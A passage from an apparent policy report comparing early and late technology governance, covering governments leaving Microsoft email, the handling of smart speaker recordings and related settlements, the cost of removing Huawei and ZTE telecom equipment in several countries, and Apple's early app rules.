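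The board could recommend changes but not order them. Microsoft made the access logs available to more customers at no extra charge and started a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote of "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve. The comment carries some weight because Joyce had sat on the board and seen the evidence. However, the board's report also mentioned a separate intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers working for another state had reached Microsoft's corporate email. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

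The theft doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about catching up. One company could repair the whole system within days of learning what was wrong, far faster than the 700,000 smaller servers adopted encryption. But a single stolen key could not have opened the mailboxes on all those servers. An old mail server in one office is probably easier to break into than Microsoft's cloud, but a thief who succeeds gets only that office's mail.

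### Leaving a large provider

Some European governments now want to leave Microsoft, mainly because they fear dependence on an American company and less because of security flaws. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone furthest. In October 2025 it announced that it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million emails and calendar entries, from Microsoft's mail software to the open-source products Open-Xchange and Thunderbird in about six months. The state expects to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million on one-off investments that year. At that rate the investment would pay for itself in a little over seven months, but these are the state's own figures and leave out the hours that staff spend learning new programs.

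Mail was an early part of a larger move to open-source software. *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) reported that the state was switching 60,000 computers to open-source systems. By September, just over 200 employees of the state chancellery had moved from Windows to Linux, according to heise online (2026). In October, ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported a survey in which 49% of state employees rated the change positively. That is respectable for a compulsory change of office software, but about half the staff were neutral or unhappy.

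Others are moving more cautiously. Neighbouring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern wants more than 50,000 employees to use open-source systems in the long term, according to Tageblatt's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern verabschiedet sich von Microsoft* (2026), but WinFuture's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern streicht jetzt erste Microsoft-Cloud-Dienste* (2026) reported that the state does not plan a complete exit from Microsoft for now. The Swiss government is testing openDesk, a German package of open-source office software (Kobie, *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial*, 2026). In the pilot, Open-Xchange replaces Microsoft's mail system, according to Born's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026).

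The International Criminal Court in The Hague had a more urgent reason to stop using Microsoft's software. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. By September 2026 the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

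The move came just in time, because on 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court and gave American companies six months to end their business with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). One of the temporary exemptions covers telecommunications and enterprise software (Treasury notice, quoted in Mr. Sanctions, 2026, *October 9, 2026*), but the government can withdraw it at any time.

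The only public figure for the court's costs is weakly sourced. *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews that cites the state news agency TASS, reported that the draft budget for 2027 contains more than €1 million to keep the court's computer systems running, including the switch to non-American services, plus €140,000 for consultants. Even several times that amount would be a modest price for an institution whose work could otherwise stop.

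Dependence on American companies may be a bigger obstacle than money. The Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) quotes a court official as saying that more than 90% of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies in early 2025, and a sanctions researcher there thinks complete separation is nearly impossible. European suppliers are nervous as well, because they could lose access to American banks. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), again citing TASS and an unnamed diplomat, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of secure email, had declined new contracts with the court.

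Because every provider still follows the old SMTP standard, an organisation with its own domain can leave its provider by pointing its MX record at a new server. It keeps its addresses and can still write to people at Google and Microsoft. The hard parts are moving archives and calendars and retraining staff. Someone with a gmail.com address has an easier move in every other respect, but can't keep the address and has to give every bank, shop and friend the new one.

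## Smart speakers: what changed after the recordings became known

Smart speaker owners depend on one company even more than email users do. An Echo works only with Amazon's servers, so an owner who dislikes Amazon's terms can't move the device to another provider. Amazon can also change how every Echo handles recordings on its own. It added protections after journalists reported in 2019 that its reviewers listened to customers' recordings. It later added another, which it withdrew in 2025.

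### From the wake word to the answer

The steps below come from Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Other makers' speakers work along similar lines but differ in what they keep.

1. The Echo compares the sounds in the room with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, such as "Alexa". Nothing leaves the home at this point.
2. When the pattern matches, a light or tone signals that recording has begun, and the Echo streams the audio to Amazon's servers.
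3. A more powerful program on the servers checks for the wake word again. If it doesn't find one, Amazon ends the stream, but some sound has already left the home.
4. Amazon turns the speech into a text transcript, works out the request and sends back an answer. If the request goes to a "skill", an add-on from another company, that company may receive the transcript but not the recording.
5. Amazon saves the recording and the transcript in the customer's account, unless the customer has chosen otherwise.
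6. People review what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample" of these exchanges and correct mistakes, for example where Alexa took "Austin" for "Boston".

The Echo sometimes mistakes another sound, such as the name "Alex" or a voice on television, for the wake word. The check in the third step catches some of these false wakes, and Amazon saves the rest like any other request.

Customers can delete their recordings and transcripts, or have Amazon delete them automatically after 3 or 18 months. Amazon may still keep other records, such as what Alexa did in response to a request. It may also continue using systems it trained on the recordings before they were deleted.

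### What the reviewers heard

*The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019) recounts Bloomberg's April 2019 report that Amazon had teams around the world listening to Alexa recordings. According to Digital Trends' coverage of the same report, a reviewer could handle as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or one every 32 seconds. Reviewers saw the customer's first name, account number and device serial number, but not the home address. They sometimes shared amusing clips in internal chatrooms, and several said they had heard what sounded like crimes.

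Google's practice became public in July, when someone at a Dutch partner company leaked recordings to the Belgian public broadcaster VRT. VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* described more than a thousand of them. In 153 cases the user had not said the wake phrase, according to SiliconANGLE's *Privacy fail* (2019), and the clips included domestic violence and confidential business calls. Those cases make up about 15% of the leaked recordings, but this share doesn't measure how often speakers record by mistake, because the reviewers received only a selection of clips.

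Two weeks later the Guardian reported that contractors checking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly heard medical details and sexual encounters. They listened to less than 1% of daily activations, according to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019).

All three companies had set up the practice themselves, and no break-in was involved, so ignorance can't explain why it continued until the press reports.

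### What each company changed

Apple changed the most. It stopped human review within a week or so and confirmed the suspension in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019). From that autumn it kept audio only from users who opted in, and its own employees rather than contractors would listen to it, according to Consumer Reports (2019). Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts, so the new default protected recordings of people's voices but not everything they had said. Apple (2025) repeated in January 2025 that it still keeps no Siri recordings unless the user opts in.

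Google paused its reviews worldwide. It later limited them to recordings from users who had confirmed that they wanted their audio saved.

In August 2019, Amazon added a setting that excludes a customer's recordings from human review, and it later offered automatic deletion and the option of saving no recordings. By default, Amazon still stores recordings and may have people review them.

### What the cases cost

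The 2023 order against Amazon concerned children's recordings. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC (2023), the campaign group that had warned about microphones in 2015. Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely and had not fully honoured parents' requests to delete data. According to the FTC, the order bars Amazon from using voice, location or children's data to improve a product after a customer has told it to delete that data, and requires it to delete inactive child accounts. Amazon replied that it had discussed its children's service with the FTC before launching it.

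Under the order, Amazon now removes child profiles after 18 months without use unless a parent objects. The order did much less about models Amazon had trained before a parent asked for deletion.

Private lawsuits produced the other two sums. The Apple case began in 2019, and a judge approved a $95 million settlement on 16 October 2025, according to Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish an explanation of its opt-in (*$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*). Apple had followed the opt-in rule for six years by then, so the settlement mainly led it to delete old recordings. Claimants received about $8.02 per device for up to five devices, according to iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.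 About two-thirds of the money went to claimants, which implies claims for nearly eight million devices.

The Google case started in July 2019, the month of the leak, and ended in a $68 million settlement that a judge approved on 13 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* that the lawyers would receive $22.7 million and that about 1.49 million people had filed claims. Google denies wrongdoing.

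| Company | Sum | Set against the people affected | Time the company takes to sell that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $25 million, July 2023 | About $31 per child profile | About 16 minutes |
| Apple | $95 million, October 2025 | $8.02 per claimed device | About 2 hours |
| Google | $68 million, October 2026 | About $2.27 per member of the consumer class | About 1½ hours |

The time for Amazon is based on its sales in the third quarter of 2026, which were $201.9 billion (Amazon, 2026). The other two times assume sales of $400 billion a year, which Apple and Google's parent company both exceeded in 2025. The consumer class had 30 million members, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. The settlement also covers other people whom Google's devices recorded, so the actual figure per person is lower.

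Sums this small can't have changed the companies' incentives much. American banks had to cover the full cost of cash-machine fraud, but nobody has tried to make a speaker company pay for all the privacy lost.

The Google case also shows why that would be hard. Before the settlement, the judge let buyers sue as a group over a product that did not match its description, but not people whom the device had recorded by mistake or whose recordings a reviewer had heard. The settlement pays both groups, but buyers should get roughly $18 to $56 each and people in the privacy group $2 to $10. Apple has agreed to pay $250 million for launching new Siri features late, more than two and a half times what it paid over the recordings, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). Buyers of a particular iPhone are much easier to identify than people whom Siri overheard, which probably explains part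 of the difference.

### The end of on-device processing

In 2021 Amazon introduced an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. With it on, the Echo converted speech to text itself, so the audio stayed in the home, but the text still went to Amazon. The Washington Times (2025) reported that only the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 offered it.

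On 14 March 2025 Amazon emailed people who used the option to say that the option would end two weeks later. It moved them to "Don't save recordings", under which Amazon's servers receive the audio and delete it after processing. Amazon keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation. People on this setting also lose Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking.

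The replacement sounds similar, but customers have to trust Amazon to delete the audio as promised, and they can't check that it does. With the old option, the recording never reached Amazon, so there was nothing for it to delete. The FTC's complaint two years earlier had been about this problem, which it described as Amazon's "failing to follow through with its stated practices".

### Speakers with language models

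Amazon made the change while it was rebuilding Alexa around large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The new version, Alexa+, can hold a conversation and carry out tasks such as ordering a taxi. Google began replacing Assistant with its Gemini models on home speakers later in 2025.

Alexa+ had about 100,000 users in May 2025, when 600 million Alexa devices were in use, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals*. It was available to more than a million by the end of June, and Dataconomy (2026) reported that tens of millions could opt in by January 2026. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) reported that Amazon began upgrading many Prime subscribers automatically that month, and that they could return to the old assistant by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus". Some users said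 the command didn't always work, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*.

By October, Amazon (2026) reported "hundreds of millions" of customers for "the new Alexa experiences". That probably overstates the number of people talking to speakers. Alexa for Shopping, an assistant in Amazon's store, alone had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* forecast that 22.7% of the American population, about 77 million people, would use Alexa in 2026.

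The price also encourages people to accept the upgrade. Alexa+ reached Japan on 29 October 2026 as a free trial version. It will later cost 3,000 yen a month, but Prime members will get it at no extra charge (ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026)). Prime members in the United States don't pay extra either.

Joining Alexa+ automatically changes one privacy setting by turning on Follow Up Mode, which keeps the Echo listening after an answer so that the user can continue without the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the device may treat a remark to someone else in the room as a request. If the user leaves Alexa+, Follow Up Mode stays on until someone switches it off.

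The new speakers can collect more than speech. If customers link an email account, Amazon stores details from their messages, such as contacts and upcoming events. One of the Echo models announced in October can recognise a cereal box with its camera and reorder the cereal.

### Did Amazon need the data?

Amazon said it ended on-device processing because its new features depend on "the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud", according to the email quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. That is plausible for Alexa+, since large language models need far more computing power than a $100 speaker has. But a speaker could still turn speech into text at home and send only the text, as the three Echo models had done. EMARKETER's *Alexa devices will send all requests to Amazon servers* reports that the change also applied to people who never joined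 Alexa+.

Using the cloud's computing power does not in itself require keeping the recordings. Amazon says it needs to train its models on real conversations so that Alexa can understand different accents and ways of speaking. It also has commercial reasons to want people to talk to Alexa. Customers complete three times as many purchases with Alexa+ as with the old version, according to Amazon's figures in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026), and EMARKETER calls Alexa+ the company's hub for advertising on connected devices.

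This evidence explains Amazon's defaults better than it explains the withdrawal of the on-device option. Particle News, a news aggregator, reported that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used that option. Recordings from so few people could hardly have improved a model, and Amazon moved those customers to a setting under which it doesn't save their audio anyway. The simplest explanation is probably that Amazon didn't want to maintain a separate system for them. Apple's opt-in rule is evidence that a company can run a voice assistant without keeping recordings by default, though the delay of its new Siri features makes Apple an imperfect example.

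### Did users object?

The figure of 0.03% is weaker evidence that people didn't mind than it looks, because it partly reflects how few could use the option, which worked on three models and only in the United States. If one customer in twenty owned a suitable device (an assumed figure), about 0.6% of those who could choose the option did, which is still very few.

Smart speaker ownership in the United States kept rising after the recordings became known. According to secondhand reports in early 2026, only a low single-digit percentage of users opted out of Alexa+.

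But people can't object to something they don't know about. In a 2019 study, Nathan Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Almost half didn't know that the companies kept their recordings permanently and that they could review them. Only a quarter had ever looked at their recordings, and very few had deleted any. The sample was small, but the result fits what happened with Android's permission prompts. People refused about one request in six, hundreds of times the share that sought out Amazon's on-device option. The two choices differ in other ways too, but people saw Android's prompts without having to look for them.

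The owners in Malkin's survey didn't think their own recordings were especially sensitive. They were more protective of recordings of children and guests, and strongly opposed advertisers or other companies using any of the recordings. Low use of the settings is weak evidence of how guests feel, because the account holder controls them and a visitor may not know the speaker is there.

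## Telecom equipment: the cost of removing a supplier early and late

Apple, Google and Amazon changed phones and speakers by sending out new software. An update doesn't solve the problem when a government distrusts the equipment maker, because the maker would be the one sending it. Governments call an equipment maker a high-risk supplier if they judge it open to pressure from a foreign state. They can limit where operators use its equipment, stop them from buying more, or make them remove it.

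Australia, Britain, the United States and the EU all had to decide what to do about Huawei and ZTE, but at different stages of building their networks. Comparing them is therefore close to a before-and-after test of whether removing a supplier early costs less than removing it late.

### Why operators struggle to swap a supplier

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the base stations and antennas that communicate with phones. The core identifies customers and directs their calls and data.

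Most operators built 5G on top of 4G. A phone in such a network uses both signals at once, so the two sets of radio equipment have to work closely together. Howard Watson, BT's technology chief, told MPs in July 2020 that both therefore had to come from the same supplier, according to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Moving from 3G to 4G had been easier because operators could add the new equipment separately. In mid-2025, 98.7% of EU 5G coverage still depended on a 4G core, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). An operator that bought Huawei's 4G radios had therefore more or less chosen Huawei for 5G too. Paul David described the same interrelatedness between typists and keyboards.

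Scott Petty of Vodafone UK told the same hearing that adding 5G to an existing base station takes it out of service for a day or two, while changing its supplier takes two to three weeks. Engineers have to switch off and remove the old equipment, then install and test the replacement, sometimes after closing a street and bringing in a crane. Vodafone had 18,000 base stations, and about a third used Huawei.

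Those figures allow a rough check on the operators' warnings. Replacing 6,000 sites at two to three weeks each means 12,000 to 18,000 weeks of lost service, added up across the sites. Over three years, an average of about 77 to 115 sites would be out of service at any time, at most 0.6% of Vodafone's network. Over the seven and a half years to the end of 2027, the average would be 31 to 46. Neither looks like a national blackout. But BT had Huawei equipment in two-thirds of its 4G radio network, so it had much more to replace. ITPro's *Vodafone, BT* quotes BT as saying that removal within three years "would literally mean blackouts". These averages also don't account for sites clustered in the same town or the limited number of crews who can do the work.

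Finally, operators have few other suppliers to choose from. Petty named Ericsson and Nokia as the only realistic replacements at scale, since Samsung lacked the 2G and 3G technology that British networks still ran. Operators hoped for Open RAN, a set of standards that would let them combine parts from several makers, but expected it to be ready for big cities only around 2025. Watson said that by then BT would already have bought a lot of new equipment, which it needed to keep for seven years. Operators that replace a supplier in a hurry can therefore end up dependent on two others.

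### Australia: exclusion before 5G

Australia's exclusion of Huawei from the National Broadband Network, a fixed network, became public in March 2012, when construction was still in its early stages. The government acted on advice from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. On 23 August 2018 the government told mobile operators that their networks might be left unprotected if they used 5G suppliers who were likely to have to obey a foreign government's orders in conflict with Australian law. The announcement named no company, but Huawei said officials had told it that the ban covered Huawei and ZTE. Commercial 5G service in Australia began the following year.

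The reasoning was partly legal and partly technical. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In 4G, governments had managed the risk by keeping Huawei out of the core and allowing it in the radio network. In 5G, operators can move some sensitive functions from the core closer to the antennas so that the network responds faster. Mike Burgess, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, argued in October 2018 that the distinction between core and edge would collapse, so that a threat anywhere in the network would threaten all of it. Simeon Gilding, a former senior official there, later wrote that his colleagues had tried and failed to design controls good enough to make high-risk suppliers acceptable. British experts examined the same technology and thought the core and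 edge could be kept separate.

The best-documented cost was TPG's. The broadband company was building Australia's fourth mobile network with small Huawei antennas, which it planned to upgrade to 5G. It cancelled the network in January 2019, after spending about A$100 million and finishing or starting work on about 900 sites, and wrote off A$227 million in its next half-year accounts.

TPG had a reason to blame the ban, however. A week after the ban was announced, TPG agreed to merge with Vodafone's Australian business. The competition regulator opposed the merger because it thought TPG might otherwise build a network and compete. A court rejected that view in February 2020, and the merger went ahead. If the ban did end TPG's plans, Australians may have lost more from not having a fourth competitor than from the abandoned antennas.

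Australia's 5G ban was only partly early, because Vodafone's Australian network already ran largely on Huawei equipment and Optus also used some. Both had to bring in other suppliers for 5G, but the cost to them is much less clear. Even when a supplier is excluded early, operators may pay more for every later purchase because fewer companies are bidding. In a 2019 study that Huawei paid for, Oxford Economics estimated that excluding a major supplier would raise the cost of 5G investment by 8 to 29% in the eight countries it studied, including Australia.

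### Britain: from inspection to removal

Britain relied for years on the evaluation centre that opened in 2010. A board led by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing arm of the signals intelligence agency, reported on the centre's work each year from 2015. In 2018 the board could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control. In 2019 it reported that inspection had found serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, but that Huawei had made no material progress on earlier problems. The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

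In January 2020 the UK government barred high-risk suppliers from the core and other sensitive parts of 5G networks, capped their share of the access network at 35%, and gave operators until 2023 to meet the cap. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain and that nobody could guarantee the security of the resulting equipment. On 14 July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

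Oliver Dowden, the responsible minister, told Parliament what each step would cost, as Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure* reported.

| Step | Added cost | Added delay to 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of January 2020 | Up to £1 billion | 1 year |
| Ban on buying new equipment | Up to £0.5 billion | 1 year |
| Removal by the end of 2027 | "Hundreds of millions", so up to about £0.5 billion | Up to 1 year |
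| Total | Up to £2 billion | 2 to 3 years |

The limits that left Huawei in the network account for half the total cost. Removing its equipment probably costs no more than banning new purchases.

BT said in January 2020 that meeting the 35% cap on Huawei equipment would cost £500 million, partly because it would have to visit 4,000 sites where it had no other work planned. In July Watson said that removing the equipment completely would fit within the same £500 million. Mobile equipment typically lasts seven or eight years, so BT would have replaced much of its old 4G equipment by the 2027 deadline anyway. Earlier in July, BT and Vodafone had told another committee that removing Huawei's equipment would cost each of them billions of pounds, in the low single digits. Either that estimate was too high or the long deadline removed most of the expense.

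Vodafone was less fortunate, although it had half BT's exposure. It had just finished modernising its 4G network and expected the new equipment to last another seven years. It kept its cost estimate confidential, but its network chief, Andrea Donà, later said the swap had forced the company to scale back 5G (City AM, *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*).

The deadlines became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 operators. That month it also extended the core network deadline from January to December 2023. BT missed the new deadline, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024), although its mobile brand EE met the 35% cap for 5G access equipment. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, January 2026) reported that replacement was taking longer than expected and quoted a consultant,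 Ben Poskaitis, who partly blamed the replacement work for London's poor 5G.

It is hard to say how much remains. When asked whether the four big mobile companies had met each stage of the directions, Ofcom, the communications regulator, answered in April 2026 that the ministry would hold that information and that Ofcom's own progress reports went to the minister (Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026)). About a year before the final deadline, the public therefore has little information besides the operators' own statements.

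### The United States: a removal order without enough money

American carriers told the FCC in September 2020 that replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $1.8 billion. That December Congress provided $1.9 billion, which looked sufficient. When carriers submitted detailed applications, the FCC approved estimates totalling $4.98 billion, leaving a $3.08 billion shortfall. The agency could at first promise small carriers only about 39.5% of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

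Congress let the FCC borrow the difference in December 2024, and the agency did so in March 2025, more than four years after the original appropriation. Small carriers then got the full amount and a new deadline of May 2026, which the FCC extended for many of them. By the end of that month it had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, about 30% of the estimates. It repaid the loan in September with money from a radio spectrum auction that raised $3.57 billion. The government could have used that money for something else, so removal still had a cost.

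Carriers also made it harder for one another to get replacement equipment. In the latest status updates, about 35% reported trouble getting it, up from 17% six months earlier, and some mentioned higher prices and more competition for what was available. A shared deadline sends all the buyers to the same few suppliers at once, and an EU-wide deadline would create a much longer queue.

### The European Union: still undecided

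In January 2020 the EU recommended that its members limit high-risk suppliers, but did not require them to. Some did, and Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 to remove Chinese components from 5G cores by the end of 2026. Strand Consult, a consultancy that disputes the operators' cost figures, still finds that high-risk suppliers have 58% of the market in Germany, 70% in Austria and 24% in Spain. Most of the remaining high-risk equipment is in the radio network, where replacement is slowest. By the start of 2026, more than 95% of mobile cores came from other suppliers.

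In January 2026 the Commission proposed a binding rule that would let it designate high-risk countries and restrict equipment from companies based in, owned by or controlled from them, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove such equipment from 5G networks. BT had said that removing equipment in that time would cause blackouts.

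Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Commission's staff put it at €3.4 to €4.3 billion a year for three years. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) estimates €30 to €40 billion, with a central figure of €35 billion. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, with the consultancy KPMG, claimed about €370 billion in losses for the whole economy, of which GSMA Intelligence attributes €57.4 billion to telecoms.

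| Estimate | Who stood behind it | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The Commission, which proposed the law | 5G mobile networks, minus normal replacement | €10.2–12.9 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | Seven operator groups, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Vodafone, which would have to pay for removal | Mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion |
| China Chamber of Commerce | A business group for Chinese companies, with KPMG | Telecoms losses over five years, including indirect ones | €57.4 billion |

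Much of the difference between the Commission's and the operators' cost estimates comes from what they cover, as Huang (2026) pointed out in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*. The Commission left out fixed broadband and the transport links that carry traffic between sites, which make up €16 billion of the operators' €35 billion. For mobile networks alone, the operators' central figure is €19 billion, about 1.6 times the middle of the Commission's range.

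The remaining gap probably comes largely from different assumptions about what operators would have spent anyway. The Commission assumed that operators replace 10 to 15% of their equipment every year and left that spending out. Critics say the operators' study overlooks routine upgrades, according to CybersecAsia's *Questions over industry influence surface as EU considers forced removal* (2026). For the study, GSMA Intelligence extrapolated from seven groups with nearly half the EU's mobile connections. Of the surveyed operators, 71% had launched a network with high-risk equipment in the past ten years, compared with 51% of the others. The upper estimate applies the surveyed groups' cost to all operators, so it may well be too high. However, the study also leaves out write-offs of existing equipment and the cost of disruption, which would raise the estimate.

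The cost estimates on both sides of this dispute come from interested parties. Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* reports that the editor of the trade publication Light Reading called GSMA Intelligence's parent body a poor source because Huawei provides much of its funding, but added that this didn't make the study wrong. Huawei said it had no part in the work. The Commission had an interest in a low figure and did not use the operators' own data in its estimate. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the European Parliament's researchers found gaps in the Commission's analysis.

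EU governments have since moved to soften the proposed law. In September 2026 they asked for a deadline that could vary with the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. By the end of November they had reportedly also dropped the power to designate whole countries, although Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026)). The law has not passed, so the deadline and the cost could both change.

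### Did delay raise the cost?

TPG's A$227 million is a single company's write-off, Britain's £2 billion is a government's ceiling for a national 5G programme, and the operators' €35 billion covers every kind of network in 27 countries. Because these sums measure different things, comparing them doesn't show that the cost rises with each year of delay.

Britain's £2 billion comes to about £30 per person, or roughly €33 at the exchange rate of the time. Removal from the EU's mobile networks would cost €23 to €29 per person by the Commission's estimate and €36 to €49 by the operators'. The British figure falls between the two, even though the EU would start several years later, so the estimates depend more on who made them than on when removal begins. The comparison is crude, because prices have risen since 2020 and Huawei's share differs between countries, but it gives no sign that costs rise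 steeply with delay.

The American figures rose from $1.8 billion to $4.98 billion in about two years, but delay probably didn't cause that increase either. The FCC had already stopped carriers from spending its subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment in mid-2020, so they had little reason to install much more. Better estimates and additional applicants are more likely explanations.

Earlier purchases explain more of the cost. When Britain set its limits, 5G was only about seven months old there, and most of what operators had to replace was 4G equipment. Australia's operators had the same problem in 2018. To avoid it, governments would have had to exclude the supplier before operators chose their 4G suppliers.

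Australia excluded Huawei from its national broadband network while construction was still at an early stage, and nobody has had to remove its equipment since. Britain let BT sign its contract with Huawei in 2005, and in 2020 it decided against forcing Huawei's equipment out of fixed networks quickly. Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, said there was only one other suitable supplier of full-fibre equipment at scale. The delay had made removal so unattractive that the government mostly avoided it in fixed networks, so the cost of removing that equipment doesn't appear in any estimate. Estimates also leave out anything extra that Australia may have paid for its equipment.

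The cost also depends heavily on the length of the deadline. If operators replace 10 to 15% of their equipment each year, ordinary renewal covers 30 to 45% of it in three years but 70 to 100% in seven. This is consistent with BT being able to remove Huawei completely for the cost of meeting the cap. Vodafone's experience shows that the average doesn't apply to companies that have just bought new equipment.

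A government can therefore make late removal cheap by allowing enough time, but the risk then remains for most of the equipment's normal life. If the danger is serious, seven more years of exposure is a further harm that none of the estimates includes. The danger was perhaps less urgent than the ban implied if a seven-year delay is acceptable.

### Security or trade?

Some people attribute these costs to trade policy or geopolitics rather than security. Huawei's British spokesman, Ed Brewster, said the ban was "about US trade policy and not security". Kevan Jones, a Labour MP at the July 2020 hearing, said he still supported the 35% cap and that the new decision had to do with geopolitics. China's commerce ministry accused EU countries of "overstretching" the idea of national security, according to *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency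 Xinhua.

They have a fair amount of evidence. British experts had judged in January that they could manage the risk, and the government attributed the reversal to American sanctions. President Trump had suggested in 2019 that Huawei might form part of a trade deal, which would be hard to justify if the danger could not be managed. Dowden also left Huawei's equipment in 2G, 3G and 4G networks and said it posed no security risk (Johnston, 2020, *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*). The flaws that British inspectors found looked like poor engineering rather than sabotage. Bans on suppliers did not prevent the Salt Typhoon intrusions, in which hackers linked to China entered American carriers' networks.

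The security concern is much older than the trade dispute. British intelligence had warned about Huawei in private by 2008, and Australia acted against the company in 2012, six years before the American tariffs. A trade measure can also create a security problem. Once Huawei had to replace its chips, British inspectors would have faced products they had never examined, from a company that had struggled to fix the products they had already inspected. Poor engineering is also dangerous in itself, because a hostile state can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

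The evidence suggests that governments distrusted Huawei because of security concerns, but that Britain banned it in July 2020 largely because of American trade policy. If so, late security review accounts for only part of the £2 billion cost. The first £1 billion came from limits that the government had adopted after its own review, before the new American sanctions. The rest followed from those sanctions, which an earlier British inspection could not have prevented, though it could have reduced their cost if it had led BT to buy less Huawei 4G equipment.

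## Early rules and design choices: which ones lasted

Early rules and design choices are the main evidence for *q*, the chance that early action is misdirected. An early measure has lasted if it is still in force, still binds newcomers and still serves its original purpose. A measure can meet all three conditions without having done any good, and some very durable ones did harm.

### The iPhone's rules for apps

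When the iPhone went on sale in June 2007, Apple allowed no outside software on it except web pages. Owners broke the phone's locks to install programs anyway. In October, Steve Jobs promised to release official developer tools the following year, saying they would take time because Apple wanted to open the phone while protecting its owners from viruses and privacy attacks. The App Store opened in July 2008, when Apple had sold about six million iPhones, and about two and a half years before a quarter of Americans had a smartphone.

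Apple's staff reviewed each app before listing it. Apple then approved the app with a digital signature, like the one that protects software updates, and the phone would not run code without a valid signature. Each app also ran in a "sandbox", which prevented it from reading other apps' files.

App review, signing and the sandbox can fail separately. In 2015 attackers circulated an altered copy of Apple's programming tools, and Chinese developers who used it unknowingly built malicious code into their apps. Apple reviewed and signed more than 2,500 of these apps, and about 128 million people downloaded them, according to internal emails that emerged in the games company Epic's lawsuit against Apple. Review and signing both failed, but the sandbox still kept the infected apps away from other apps' data. But until 2012 the sandbox had let any app copy the owner's address book without asking,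 and Apple added a permission prompt only after the social network Path had done so.

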